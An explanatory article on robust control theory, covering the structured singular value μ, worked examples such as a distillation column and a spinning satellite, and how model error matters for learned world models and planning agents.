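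$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad DMD^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest singular value has dropped from 100 to 1, while the machine is the same as before.

The relative error within a single channel does not depend on the units. A pump that delivers 10% too much pressure does so whether the pressure is measured in bars or hundredths of a bar. But an error that leads from the first channel to the second becomes a hundred times larger in the new units, so the destabilising entry of 0.01 becomes 1. The singular value of 100 therefore reflected sensitivity to errors between channels, which a diagonal Δ excludes.

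The general argument takes one line. If *D* has one positive number for each block, it commutes with Δ, meaning that *D*Δ = Δ*D*, and so

$$\det(I - M\Delta) = \det(I - DMD^{-1}\Delta)$$

An allowed error that destabilises the original loop destabilises the rescaled one too, and the reverse also holds. The two loops have the same μ. Since μ never exceeds the largest singular value, every choice of *D* gives a valid upper bound:

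$$\mu(M) \le \bar\sigma(DMD^{-1})$$

The engineer looks for the *D* that makes the right side smallest. Even a poor choice is safe, because the resulting bound is never below μ. For *M*, the *D* above gives an upper bound of 1 and the spectral radius gives a lower bound of 1, so μ is exactly 1. The same *D* turns *N* into a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose largest singular value is 2, which again equals μ.

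A computer can search for the best scaling efficiently because the problem is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a false minimum. The result equals μ when Δ has at most three full blocks, none of them repeated. With more blocks it can be higher than μ, but Doyle (1985) reported in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* that extensive numerical trials with complex errors had never found a gap of more than about 15%.

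Trying particular errors gives a lower bound on μ. Doyle proved in 1982 that at least one of the smallest destabilising errors has all its blocks at full size, as in the example with δ₁ = δ₂ = 1. The search can therefore keep every block at full size and vary only the blocks' directions and timing. It may still stop at an error that is not the worst. But if the lower bound is close to the upper bound, the engineer knows μ almost exactly and has a specific bad case to simulate.

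### A performance target as one more error

So far μ has answered a question about stability. A small addition makes it answer the question of performance as well.

Suppose the designer wants the gain from an outside disturbance *d* to the weighted tracking error *e* to stay below 1 for every model error in the set. By the small gain theorem, a stable system has a gain below 1 exactly when it remains stable with its output connected back to its input through any stable block with a gain of up to 1. The designer can therefore add an imaginary block of this kind, Δ*ₚ*, that takes *e* as its input and produces *d*. If the loop stays stable for every such block and every model error in the set, the gain from *d* to *e* always stays below 1.

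Performance has to hold for all model errors, so the loop has to remain stable for every combination of Δ and Δ*ₚ*. That is a stability question about a larger block-diagonal error:

$$\hat\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \Delta & 0 \\ 0 & \Delta_P \end{pmatrix}$$

The system has robust performance if and only if its μ for this enlarged structure stays below 1 at every frequency. In 1985 Doyle called this theorem "the real payoff" of using μ. It also means that every robust performance problem is structured. Even if only the size of the model error is known, the model error and the performance block are still separate, so the larger matrix still has zeros off the diagonal.

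For a single loop, the theorem gives back the test |*W*₁*S*| + |*W*₂*T*| < 1. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, derive it from a matrix that, with *W*₁ as the performance weight and *W*₂ as the error weight, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -W_2 T & -W_2 T \\ W_1 S & W_1 S \end{pmatrix}$$

The upper row describes what reaches the model error, and the lower row describes the weighted tracking error. The loop loses stability when

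$$1 + W_2T\,\Delta - W_1S\,\Delta_P = 0$$

In the worst case, the two blocks are the same size and timed so that their effects add up. The smallest size that can then destabilize the loop is one divided by |*W*₁*S*| + |*W*₂*T*|, so this sum is μ. For the slow signal tested earlier, μ is 0.69, while the matrix has a spectral radius of 0.31 and a largest singular value of 0.76. Rescaling the matrix lowers its largest singular value to 0.69, which equals μ.

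The same approach can calculate the worst-case performance. In another of NASA's examples, a plant with two inputs oscillates at a natural frequency known to within 10%, and each input has an additional error that grows at high frequencies. The loop would remain stable even if all these errors were 2.2 times as large as modelled. On the nominal plant, the tracking error is at most 1.13 times the size of the reference signal. For the worst plant in the modelled set, this factor rises to 2.16, a loss of performance that a check of stability alone would miss.

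### The distillation column

*Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) gives a practical example, a distillation column, which is a tower that separates a liquid mixture into a light component at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. The column had 40 trays, and its top product was meant to be 99% light component and its bottom product 1%. Operators control these compositions with two flows. Reflux is liquid that they return to the top of the tower, and boilup is vapour that they produce by heating the bottom.

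In the paper's simplified linear model, the final changes in the compositions are

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{top} \\ \text{bottom} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.878 & -0.864 \\ 1.082 & -1.096 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \text{reflux} \\ \text{boilup} \end{pmatrix}$$

and the column approaches them with a time constant of 75 minutes. Both compositions are in terms of the light component.

Raising the reflux while lowering the boilup changes how much product leaves at each end, and both compositions move a lot. Raising both flows together makes both products only slightly purer. The singular values, 1.972 and 0.0139, measure this difference. Their ratio, the condition number, is about 142. A matrix with a high condition number is called ill-conditioned.

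An obvious way to control such a column is to invert the model, so that the controller makes large moves in the direction where the column responds weakly. On the nominal model, when the operator asks for one unit more at the top and no change at the bottom, the top composition rises by one unit with a time constant of 1.43 minutes and the bottom composition does not change.

The researchers then made the change in reflux 20% larger than the controller commanded, and the change in boilup 20% smaller. They considered errors of this size reasonable for flows in a chemical plant. Both compositions rose to about 6 before settling at their target values of 1 and 0.

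To raise the top composition by one unit, the inverting controller must command about 39.9 more units of reflux and 39.4 more of boilup. Their large effects nearly cancel, leaving the small change desired. With the errors, the column receives 47.9 and 31.5 units instead, whose effects no longer cancel, so the compositions overshoot. Without further correction, they would end up at about 14.8 and 17.2. Feedback reduces the peak to 6, but the products still go far off target before it corrects them.

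If both flows had been 20% too large, the cancellation would still have held and the loop would only have responded 20% more strongly. As with the matrix *N*, errors with opposite signs cause the problem, so an engineer who tested only the same change to both gains would have missed it.

To calculate μ, Skogestad and colleagues allowed input errors of 20% for slow signals, rising to 100% at about 1 radian per minute. The performance target corresponded roughly to a time constant of 20 minutes, much slower than the inverting controller's nominal response. It also allowed feedback to amplify disturbances at most twofold. Each entry in the table has to be below 1 for the design to pass.

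| Controller | Flows it adjusts | μ, nominal performance | μ, robust stability | μ, robust performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting | Reflux and boilup | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Two separate loops | Reflux and boilup | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Designed to minimise μ | Reflux and boilup | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Inverting | Top product and boilup | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

With reflux and boilup, the inverting controller meets the target on the nominal model and keeps the loop stable for errors almost twice as large as assumed. In a single loop, those two results would limit the robust performance figure to 1.03, but here it is 5.78. To guarantee performance, the engineer would have to shrink the errors by that factor, to about 3.5% for slow signals, and loosen the performance target by the same factor. Turning the controller down lowers the figure, but only to 3.3 at the best setting.

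Two separate loops, one for each composition, are barely affected by the input errors, but they don't correct the column's uneven response. The time constant is 0.21 minutes for changes in the easy direction and 30 minutes for changes in the hard direction. Skogestad and Morari (1988), in *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column*, found the same weakness of inversion in a more realistic model, where a controller that cancels the interaction at steady state was unacceptable because of errors in the flows.

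The third controller came from μ-synthesis, which alternates between finding the best H-infinity controller for a fixed scaling *D* and finding the best scaling for that controller. This process does not always reach the best possible result. Here it produced a controller that compensates only partly for the column's uneven response and nearly meets the target. Skogestad and colleagues expected that engineers would rarely install such controllers. They valued μ mainly for analysis, and the optimal controller as an indication of how well any linear controller could do.

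In the last row of the table, the controller adjusts different flows. It sets the flow of the top product directly, along with the boilup, so an error in the boilup no longer disturbs the amount of product leaving the column. The plant is still ill-conditioned, with a condition number of 70.8, but the inverting controller passes the test and keeps its time constant of 1.43 minutes even with the 20% errors.

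A bound on size alone would have rejected this design. When Skogestad and colleagues repeated the calculation with a full matrix of the same size for the input errors, μ for robust performance rose from just below 1 to about 4.1. The full matrix allows a change in the boilup command to alter the product flow, which is the one error this arrangement avoids. When the inputs are reflux and boilup, full and diagonal matrices give the same values of μ. Independent errors are then already as harmful as any errors of that size, so the size bound is not too cautious.

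Structure also matters for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The four gains in the column's matrix vary a great deal with operating conditions. If the engineer lets them vary independently, errors of 0.7% are enough to make the matrix singular, and the two flows could then no longer control the two compositions separately. This does not happen in a real column, because the gains change together. Skogestad and colleagues represented most of that variation with a single unknown number. This let them allow a gain uncertainty of 35%, while μ for the μ-synthesis controller rose only from 1.06 to 1.24.

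Where an error enters can matter as much as its size. When the researchers moved the 20% errors from the flows to the measured compositions, μ for the inverting controller on reflux and boilup fell from 5.78 to 0.96. An engineer who had assumed the errors were in the measurements would have approved the controller that sent both compositions to 6.

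## What does it cost to assume structure, and what if the assumption is wrong?

For the two-channel matrix *M*, assuming no leaks between the channels raised the guaranteed tolerance from 0.01 to 1. Such an improvement requires a harder calculation, and the guarantee fails if the excluded errors occur.

### Bracketing μ

A computer can find the largest singular value of a matrix with hundreds of rows in a fraction of a second, but finding μ exactly takes far more work. One early method for real parameters sets all but two of them to the ends of their ranges and solves for the remaining two. According to ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, this method requires *N*(*N* − 1)2ᴺ⁻³ searches for *N* parameters at every error size tried, which is 80 searches for five parameters and about 50 million for twenty.

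No fast method for calculating μ is likely to work on every problem. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (Braatz, Young and colleagues, 1994) proves that calculating μ is NP-hard when some or all of the errors are real. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other problems, including some in scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found a fast method. Some robust versions of the Markov decision process are also NP-hard. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems* (Toker and Özbay, 1998) extends the result to purely complex errors and to the design of controllers. Approximating μ does not help in general either. *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* (Fu) proves that, for real errors, no fast method can guarantee an upper bound within a fixed multiple of μ, however large the multiple, unless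 that whole family of problems has fast solutions too.

These theorems concern the hardest possible problems. In practice engineers rely on the upper and lower bounds and hope that the two are close. The upper bound from rescaling, which equals μ for up to three full complex blocks, is also exact for some structures with repeated numbers. Lall (2001), in *Summary and conclusions*, counts a repeated number as two blocks and allows a total of at most three, so one repeated number and one full block qualify, but two repeated numbers do not. Lall adds that with a single scaling for all frequencies, the bound is exact for errors that may change arbitrarily over time. For a constant error, such as a badly measured mass, this bound can be too cautious because it also allows for a mass that fluctuates.

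Treating every error in a real parameter as complex gives a valid upper bound but often a poor one, because it allows an error in a spring's stiffness to delay the signal. Young, Newlin and Doyle (1991), in *μ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty*, therefore used a second scaling, *G*, that takes account of the errors being real. They aimed at problems with fewer than 100 real parameters. On random test problems, their program took about 10 seconds for matrices with 10 rows and two to three minutes for 50 rows, on a workstation of the time. The upper and lower bounds were usually close, but in a few cases they were far apart, and one can construct matrices for which the gap is arbitrarily large.

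Branch and bound can narrow such a gap. The program cuts the range of one parameter in half, computes bounds for each half, discards any half that is clearly safe and cuts the rest again. The number of pieces can double at every step, so the amount of work depends heavily on how many the program can discard early. With crude bounds and a nearly random choice of cuts, the work grew exponentially, and many problems were unfinished after 1,000 steps. Better bounds and a careful choice of cuts settled every test problem quickly. Young and colleagues expected this to hold for typical engineering problems but acknowledged that the worst case remains exponential.

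They also pointed out that μ for real errors can jump when the model changes slightly. Suppose the known part of a loop has a response of exactly 1 at some frequency. A real error of size 1 then destabilises the loop, so μ = 1. If the response is 1 + 0.001*j* instead, no real error can cancel the imaginary part, and μ at that frequency drops to 0. No engineer knows a response that precisely. The remedy is to give each real error a small complex part, which amounts to a slight uncertainty about timing. With a complex part of 1%, μ is about 1.01 in both cases.

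The jump also makes a peak in μ easy to miss. Engineers usually calculate μ at a list of frequencies, but with real parameters it may have a high, narrow peak between two of them. The calculated tolerance is then larger than the true one, so the system may fail under model errors it was calculated to tolerate. The software described in ONERA's *Robustness analysis by a μ-analysis based approach* avoids this by finding the interval around each frequency on which its bound holds, and continuing until the intervals cover the whole range.

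ONERA tested the available methods on 36 problems, including aircraft, missiles, a hard disk drive and a telescope model with 70 state variables. The largest was a biochemical network with 13 uncertain parameters, each appearing 39 times, which makes Δ a matrix with 507 rows. For the 29 problems with only real parameters, the best method for lower bounds took less than a second on average, excluding the biochemical network, which took 47 seconds. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 12.7%. Branch and bound reduced it to 0.95%, but sometimes required a very large amount of computation. For the other seven problems, ONERA obtained the exact value. So engineers can analyse machines with a few dozen uncertain parameters even though the problem is NP-hard.

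### Designing the controller and the scaling in turns

Design is less satisfactory, because the problem is no longer convex when the engineer has to choose both the controller and the scaling *D*. The μ-synthesis used for the distillation column therefore alternated between them, a procedure called D–K iteration (*K* stands for the controller). NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025) sets out the steps:

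1. Design an H-infinity controller with no rescaling.
2. Hold the controller fixed, find the best *D* at each of many frequencies, and fit a transfer function to the results.
3. Hold that function fixed and design a new controller for the rescaled plant.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the bound stops improving.

The procedure can stop even when a small change to *K* and *D* together would improve the result. Similarly, a walker in a steep diagonal valley who may step only north–south or east–west can get stuck where every permitted step leads uphill, even though the valley floor still slopes down.

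NASA calls this the most serious limitation of the method, which still works well on many engineering problems. One example is controlling a flexible rocket whose lowest bending frequency is uncertain by about 3%. An H-infinity controller designed without that uncertainty cancels the bending mode and guarantees stability only up to 76% of the modelled error. Five rounds of D–K iteration produced a controller that tolerates 2.48 times the modelled error and just meets the robust performance target, with a bound on μ of 0.98.

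In a harder example, a manufacturing process has five interacting channels, and each actuator may be up to 33% too weak or too strong and may also lag. Twelve rounds reduced the bound from 22 to 1.91, still well above the required 1. The engineer cannot tell from this number whether the target is out of reach or the search got stuck. The resulting controller had 80 state variables, although NASA could cut it to five with similar performance. NASA recommends the method for problems with fewer than 10 full blocks and fewer than three repeated numbers.

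### When an excluded error occurs

Better algorithms do nothing about the other cost. Suppose that the engineer analysed *M* with a diagonal Δ, and that the real machine has a small leak ε from the first channel into the second:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 & 0 \\ \varepsilon & \delta_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det(I - M\Delta) = 1 - \delta_1\delta_2 - 100\,\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01 and no other error, the determinant is zero, so the loop fails at a hundredth of the tolerance calculated by treating the channels as independent.

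If the engineer can establish a limit on the leak, they can repair the analysis by using the determinant to calculate which errors the two channels can still tolerate.

| Largest possible leak ε | Tolerance in each channel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 0.005 | 0.71 |
| 0.009 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0 |

ONERA's software solves problems of this type, called skewed μ problems, in which some errors keep a fixed range while the others grow until the loop fails. A leak from the second channel into the first is far less dangerous, because by itself it does no harm until it reaches a size of 100. So in the espresso machine, the engineer would need to check whether the heater's command affects the pump, and could worry much less about whether the pump's command affects the heater.

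If the first signal is in degrees and the second in bars, a leak of 0.01 means a hundredth of a bar for each degree. The engineer has to decide whether the wiring and plumbing could produce a leak that large, and can't determine this from μ or the largest singular value.

### Trefethen's objection

In *Why structured eigenvalue perturbation analysis may be inappropriate for analyzing robustness* (2007), the numerical analyst Nick Trefethen doubts that structured errors are the right thing to study, even when they describe the machine correctly. Trefethen first considers how far a matrix is from being singular. This distance matters because it equals one divided by the gain of the inverse matrix, and so measures how sensitive the solutions of a system of equations are to errors in the data. That sensitivity does not depend on which errors are physically possible. The distance is not useful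 for predicting whether the matrix will become singular, because a random error has zero probability of making it exactly singular. Trefethen suspects that the distance to instability is similar, and that people mostly want to know how strongly a system responds to disturbances.

The matrix *A* from the beginning, with 0.5 twice on the diagonal and 10 in the upper right corner, illustrates the argument. If errors can occur only on the diagonal, the system stays stable for every error smaller than 0.5. If the error can be any matrix, one of size about 0.025 is enough to destabilise the system. Even with no error in *A*, pushing the second deviation by 1 at every step makes it settle at 2 and the first at 40, which is about one divided by 0.025. The unstructured distance of about 0.025 reveals this sensitivity even if the error that would destabilise *A* can never occur, while the structured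 distance of 0.5 does not.

A control engineer can reply that this is a reason to analyse performance as well as stability. In a test of robust performance, the disturbance enters through its own full block, so the factor of 40 counts against the design even without model error. Structure then restricts only the model errors. That restriction can decide whether a design is acceptable, as it did for the distillation column controlled through the top product and boilup.

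Trefethen's objection therefore applies most to an engineer who computes only a structured stability margin. The note is tentative. Trefethen admits to being less familiar with more complicated systems, and mainly asks people to stop treating the relevance of structure as obvious. A sensible precaution is to compute the unstructured margin too. If it is much smaller, the engineer can check whether the error responsible is physically possible, as in NASA's example of the leaking command.

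### Coupled failures in a simulator

In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), a post on his graduate seminar, Recht uses μ to explain a danger in relying on simulators with randomised parameters. An engineer who considers only independent errors in a system with many inputs and outputs can conclude that the system is stable when it is far from it. Detecting the problem requires knowing how the errors depend on one another, and Recht says it is unclear how to test for this in simulation.

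A spinning satellite from NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) shows how such a failure can hide. It has two inputs, whose actuators respond with *f*₁ and *f*₂ times their nominal strength. For positive gains, the loop is stable when

$$f_1 f_2 + 100\,(1-f_1)(1-f_2) > 0$$

If either gain is exactly 1, the second term is zero and the other gain can take any positive value. But with gains of 0.9 and 1.1, the sum is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the loop is unstable.

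A tester who varies both gains at once may still miss the instability. If the simulator draws each gain evenly and independently between 0.9 and 1.1, only about one draw in 40,000 makes the loop unstable. Even the worst of these takes more than two minutes to double a deviation, so a one-minute simulation might look fine. Widening the range to between 0.8 and 1.2 makes about one draw in five unstable, and the worst doubles a deviation in under a second. But if the simulator varies only a supply voltage that scales both actuators equally, no draw makes the loop unstable.

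Recht mentions having the simulator search for the parameters that cause the most trouble. That would find the satellite's bad corner quickly, as long as the two gains can vary separately, but it would miss the leak in *M* unless someone had programmed one into the simulator.

### Where engineers get their structure

Much of the structure comes from physics. In the rocket model, the uncertainty occupies a single entry of a four-by-four matrix, because that entry contains the square of the bending frequency. In *Structured input-output analysis of oblique turbulent bands in Waleffe flow*, George and Liu (2026) took the structure for a turbulent flow from the nonlinear part of the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid motion. Their μ analysis identified the wavelength and angle of slanting bands of turbulence that detailed simulations also show.

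The ranges come from component tolerances. In the manufacturing process, each actuator has a gain between 0.67 and 1.33 and a time constant between 0.022 and 0.22 seconds. The zeros in Δ represent the assumption that no actuator's fault enters another's channel. An engineer can test such an assumption by driving one input at a time and measuring the response in the other channels, although for *M* the measurement would have to detect coupling well below 0.01. Engineers discover other couplings only when a machine fails in use, and its makers then add the cause to the model.

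Designers who use a purely learned model lack this knowledge. Dreamer 4's parameters, for example, have no data sheet listing their tolerances, and no entries in its latent state are known to correspond to a heater or a pump. Its designers therefore have no grounds for setting any entries of Δ to zero.

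## Which model errors matter once the agent acts?

Designers have no data sheet for a learned model, but they can test it on held-back recordings, and they usually take a smaller error to mean a better model. Control engineers have long known that this test can favour the wrong model, because a plant's behaviour without feedback can be a poor guide to its behaviour under feedback control.

### Two pairs of plants

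Åström and Murray, in *Robust Performance*, a chapter of their textbook on feedback, show this with three plants:

$$P_1 = \frac{100}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{100}{s-1}$$

When the command is held at 1 without feedback, the output of *P*₁ climbs towards 100 and covers 63% of the distance in the first second. *P*₂ has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, as a slightly sluggish motor might cause, and its output stays within 4.5 units of *P*₁'s throughout the climb. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* adds measurement noise to a simulated test of this kind and concludes that it would be very difficult to tell which of the two models fits the data better. After two seconds, the output of *P*₃ has passed 600 and is still accelerating, while that of *P*₁ has reached 86.

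Now let the controller command the difference between the target and the output. This is unit feedback, and it turns each plant *P* into *P*/(1 + *P*). The loop around *P*₂ is stable only if every root of the new denominator has a negative real part. The roots satisfy

$$(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2 + 100 = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad s^3 + 81s^2 + 1680s + 161{,}600 = 0$$

By the Routh test, a loop described by a cubic with positive coefficients is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients is larger than the last one. Here 81 × 1,680 is 136,080, which is less than 161,600, so the loop is unstable. It oscillates about seven times a second, and the swings double in size every half-second. Under the same feedback, *P*₁ becomes 100/(*s* + 101), whose step response settles at 0.99 within a few hundredths of a second.

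The lags destabilize the loop at about 41 radians per second. At that frequency, *P*₂ delays a sine wave by half a cycle in total, so the feedback reinforces the wave instead of opposing it, and the wave grows by 19% on each trip around the loop. A step test hardly shows this, because the gains of the two plants at that frequency are only 2.4 and 1.2, compared with 100 for constant signals. The robust stability test detects it because the relative error at 41 radians per second is 112% and *T* is 0.92, so their product exceeds 1.

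*P*₃ is the opposite case. Unit feedback turns it into 100/(*s* + 99), which is almost the same as the 100/(*s* + 101) obtained from *P*₁. The relative-error test does not cover *P*₃, because the error is 200% for constant signals and *P*₃ has an unstable mode that *P*₁ lacks. But Åström and Murray also describe an error in which some of the output leaks back into the plant's input, so that the real plant is *P*/(1 + Δ*P*). Setting Δ = −0.02 turns *P*₁ into *P*₃ exactly, and the loop around *P*₁ remains stable for leaks up to about fifty times as large.

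### A distance that allows for feedback

In *Unstable Systems and Feedback*, Zames and El-Sakkary (1981) proposed the gap metric, which measures model error without depending on finding the right way to write it. The metric compares the graphs of two plants, where a graph is the set of all pairs of finite commands and finite outputs that a plant allows. Even *P*₃ has such pairs, because some commands keep its output finite, and the controller's job is to supply them. The gap is small if every pair in either graph lies close to some pair in the other. Zames and El-Sakkary showed that the errors a feedback loop can tolerate are precisely those that are small in this metric.

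Vinnicombe (1993), in *Frequency domain uncertainty and the graph topology*, introduced a variant, the ν-gap, which is never larger than the gap metric and which engineers can calculate frequency by frequency:

$$\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2) = \max_\omega \frac{|P_1-P_2|}{\sqrt{(1+|P_1|^2)(1+|P_2|^2)}}$$

The formula applies if the two plants meet a condition on the number of unstable roots. Otherwise the distance is 1, the largest value possible. The denominator makes a difference count for little at frequencies where both plants respond strongly, since feedback can correct it there. For constant signals, *P*₁ and *P*₃ have responses of 100 and −100, so the ratio is 200/10,001, or 0.02, and it falls at higher frequencies. For *P*₁ and *P*₂ the ratio starts at zero but climbs to 0.89 at about 65 radians per second. (The textbook prints 0.98 for this pair, but JuliaControl's calculation gives 0.89.)

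The metric comes with a guarantee. The loop's margin is the smallest value, over all frequencies, of

$$\frac{|1+PC|}{\sqrt{(1+|P|^2)(1+|C|^2)}}$$

and a controller that stabilises *P* with a given margin also stabilises every plant whose ν-gap from *P* is smaller than that. For *P*₁ under unit feedback the margin is 0.71. This covers *P*₃, at a distance of 0.02, but not *P*₂, at 0.89. With no feedback at all the margin drops to 0.01 and no longer covers *P*₃, which is correct, since *P*₃ runs away when nothing controls it.

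Some controllers can stabilize two plants even when the ν-gap between them is large. JuliaControl points out that *P*₂ is stable, with a phase margin of 47 degrees, if the feedback gain is 0.2 instead of 1. Counting the factor of 0.2 as part of each plant reduces the ν-gap between *P*₁ and *P*₂ to 0.52. This is below the margin, which remains 0.71, so the guarantee now covers *P*₂ as well. Using one model in place of the other is therefore dangerous only when the controller is aggressive.

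### Fitting a model for its controller

In identification for control, engineers fit a model to data with its future use in a feedback loop in mind. Åström and Murray note that a simple model is often good enough if it describes the plant well near the crossover frequency, where the loop gain passes through 1. Larger errors are usually harmless at lower and higher frequencies, except in machines with many resonances. But the crossover frequency depends on the controller, which the engineer has yet to design from the model, so the engineer may have to fit a model, design a controller, collect data with it and fit again. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2019) advises comparing closed-loop responses and injecting test signals into the real system.

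The test signals are necessary because recordings from a running loop can hide large errors, as Recht shows algebraically in *Reticulating Splines*. Suppose that in an invented plant the next value of *x* is 1.7*x* + 2*u*, and that all the recordings come from a controller that sets *u* = −0.6*x*. The data then show only that *x* halves at every step. A model with 0.8*x* + 0.5*u* also halves *x* under that controller, so it fits the data perfectly. In this model, setting *u* = −1.6*x* would bring *x* to zero in one step, but in the real plant it turns *x* into −1.5*x*, so *x* moves further from zero at every step. Small random additions to *u* during the recordings would have revealed the difference between the model and the plant.

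In *Small World Models* (2026), another post on the same seminar, Recht doubts that Åström's example of *P*₁ and *P*₂ points to a widespread problem, and he is not convinced that most small robotics demonstrations need sophisticated robust control. A student in the seminar presented a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more accurate one. Recht advises finding out about any delay or noise between a command and its execution, which is where *P*₂ differs from *P*₁. He also thinks that a model has to be right in particular places, and that these are usually impossible to know in advance.

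### Objective mismatch and value equivalence

Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem objective mismatch. Training reduces a world model's average prediction error on recorded data, but the designers want the agent to collect reward. An error that reverses the ranking of two plans may hardly change the average, while a large error about the scenery may not affect any decision. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) lists four kinds of remedy from an earlier survey. Researchers can give more weight to the training data that matter most, treat learning and planning as one problem of probabilistic inference, or train the model through the planner, so that its parameters change according to the quality of the plans. The fourth is value equivalence.

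Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if they always agree on the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, but the model predicts the red room 90% of the time. If both rooms are worth 5, the real and predicted expected values are both 5, and the error is harmless. If a new task makes the red room worth 10 and the blue room worth nothing, the real expected value is still 5 but the model's is 9. A value-equivalent model can therefore be small and still support good decisions, but only for the policies and tasks in the chosen sets. If the sets contain every policy and every value function, only a model with the true dynamics is value equivalent to the real environment.

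### Do better-looking predictions help?

Video generators now produce convincing footage, so researchers have tried them as world models. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts a range of image and video generators into the same planning loop. A base policy proposes several plans, the generator produces the views each plan should lead to, and a scoring step chooses a plan. The agent then acts, receives the actual view from the simulated environment and plans again.

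In one task, the agent had to identify a partly hidden object inside a building and could move to get a better view. The base policy, a vision-language model, succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes. Adding Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, raised this to 58.3%. Wan2.1 normally takes its instructions as text, which gives only loose control over the camera. Training it further on recordings of actions and the views that followed raised the agent's success rate to 62.6%. With SVD, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, the agent reached 61.0% after the same kind of training, compared with 59.5% for a much larger version of Wan2.2 that had not been trained this way.

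Zhang and colleagues scored visual quality with two programs trained to imitate human preferences, and found that a high score did not guarantee success. Success rose more clearly with what they call controllability, meaning how well the predicted motion matches the intended action. Because they measured controllability by comparing predicted views with the true ones, it is a kind of prediction accuracy. Their result suggests that accuracy about the effects of actions matters more than attractive pictures, but it does not show that accuracy is unimportant.

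Some of the differences are also small. With 551 episodes, the sampling error on a success rate near 60% is about four percentage points either way. The best score, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that received text prompts and no extra training. On tasks with a robot arm, the base policy scored 44.5%. No generator beat that without extra training, and the best generator with extra training reached 46.5%, a gain of four episodes in 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view.

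Another benchmark, *WorldArena* (2026), found a similar split. The commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but gained little on robot-specific measures, and visually strong models tended to drift from the intended task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) uses the World-in-World results to question whether a better video score means a better simulator.

Accuracy over a single step can mislead too, since a planner feeds each prediction into the next. Over five steps, an error of 1 at each step adds up to about 13 if every step enlarges the earlier errors by half, while an error of 2 at each step adds up to 6.7 if every step shrinks them by a fifth. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a model whose next latent state is a linear function of the current one plus a constant, where both the function and the constant depend on the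 action. They trained it on five-step rollouts.

The model's one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times the baseline's, yet average success over four visual planning tasks rose from 82.7% to 92.7%. Most of the gain came from moving a cube with a robot arm, where success rose from 67% to 94%. Success barely changed in another task, pushing an object. The main comparison changed both the model's form and its training, and used only one trained model of each kind.

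### A penalty on uncertainty that did not prevent collisions

Wang tested two common practices, choosing the model with the smallest prediction error and treating the model's uncertainty as a warning of danger. A simulated robot had to cross an arena ten metres square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measured distances with 32 lidar beams but had no direct information about how the obstacles moved. Wang trained four world models on the same 200 recorded episodes and used the same planner with each, running model predictive control with 50 random sequences of ten actions.

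| World model | Prediction error | Average reward | Episodes ending in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent model (RSSM) | 0.72 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.90 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics plus learned correction | 1.18 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Learned network only | 1.47 | −2.15 | 14% |

Among the three models other than the ensemble, the largest error is twice the smallest, but Wang's equivalence test on the 200 episodes ruled out a gap in average reward of more than 1 between any two of them, about a quarter of the typical range. The ensemble had the second-smallest error but produced the worst planning results, even though it only averages three copies of the physics-based model. Extra data did not help the planner much. Increasing the recordings from 25 episodes to 400 cut the learned network's error from 3.42 to 1.01, but the collision rate when planning with it only fell from 16%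 to 14%.

Wang argues that this happens because much of the error is common to all the plans the robot compares. Suppose two plans have true costs of 10 and 12. If the model predicts 15 and 17, it is wrong by 5 both times, but the robot still chooses the better plan. If the model predicts 11.5 and 11, it is more accurate, but the robot chooses the worse plan. Hidden facts, such as the speed of an obstacle behind another one, may shift all the predictions together.

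A second task, balancing a pendulum with unknown damping, fits this account. Wang found no significant difference in reward between two models whose errors differed eightfold. This is weaker evidence than a test of equivalence. But when Wang tried to train a model to rank actions correctly, the action it ranked highest still differed from the truly best one 94% of the time. So the models may plan equally well partly because they all lack the same hidden information.

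For the second habit, Wang kept the model and planner fixed and added a penalty to the cost of each plan. One penalty was ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of separately trained models. Methods such as MOPO use it to keep an agent cautious. The alternatives were the smallest lidar distance along the plan, the time until an obstacle came too close, and the output of a small network trained on past collisions. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

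| Weight of the penalty | Ensemble disagreement | Collision network | Time to collision | Smallest lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

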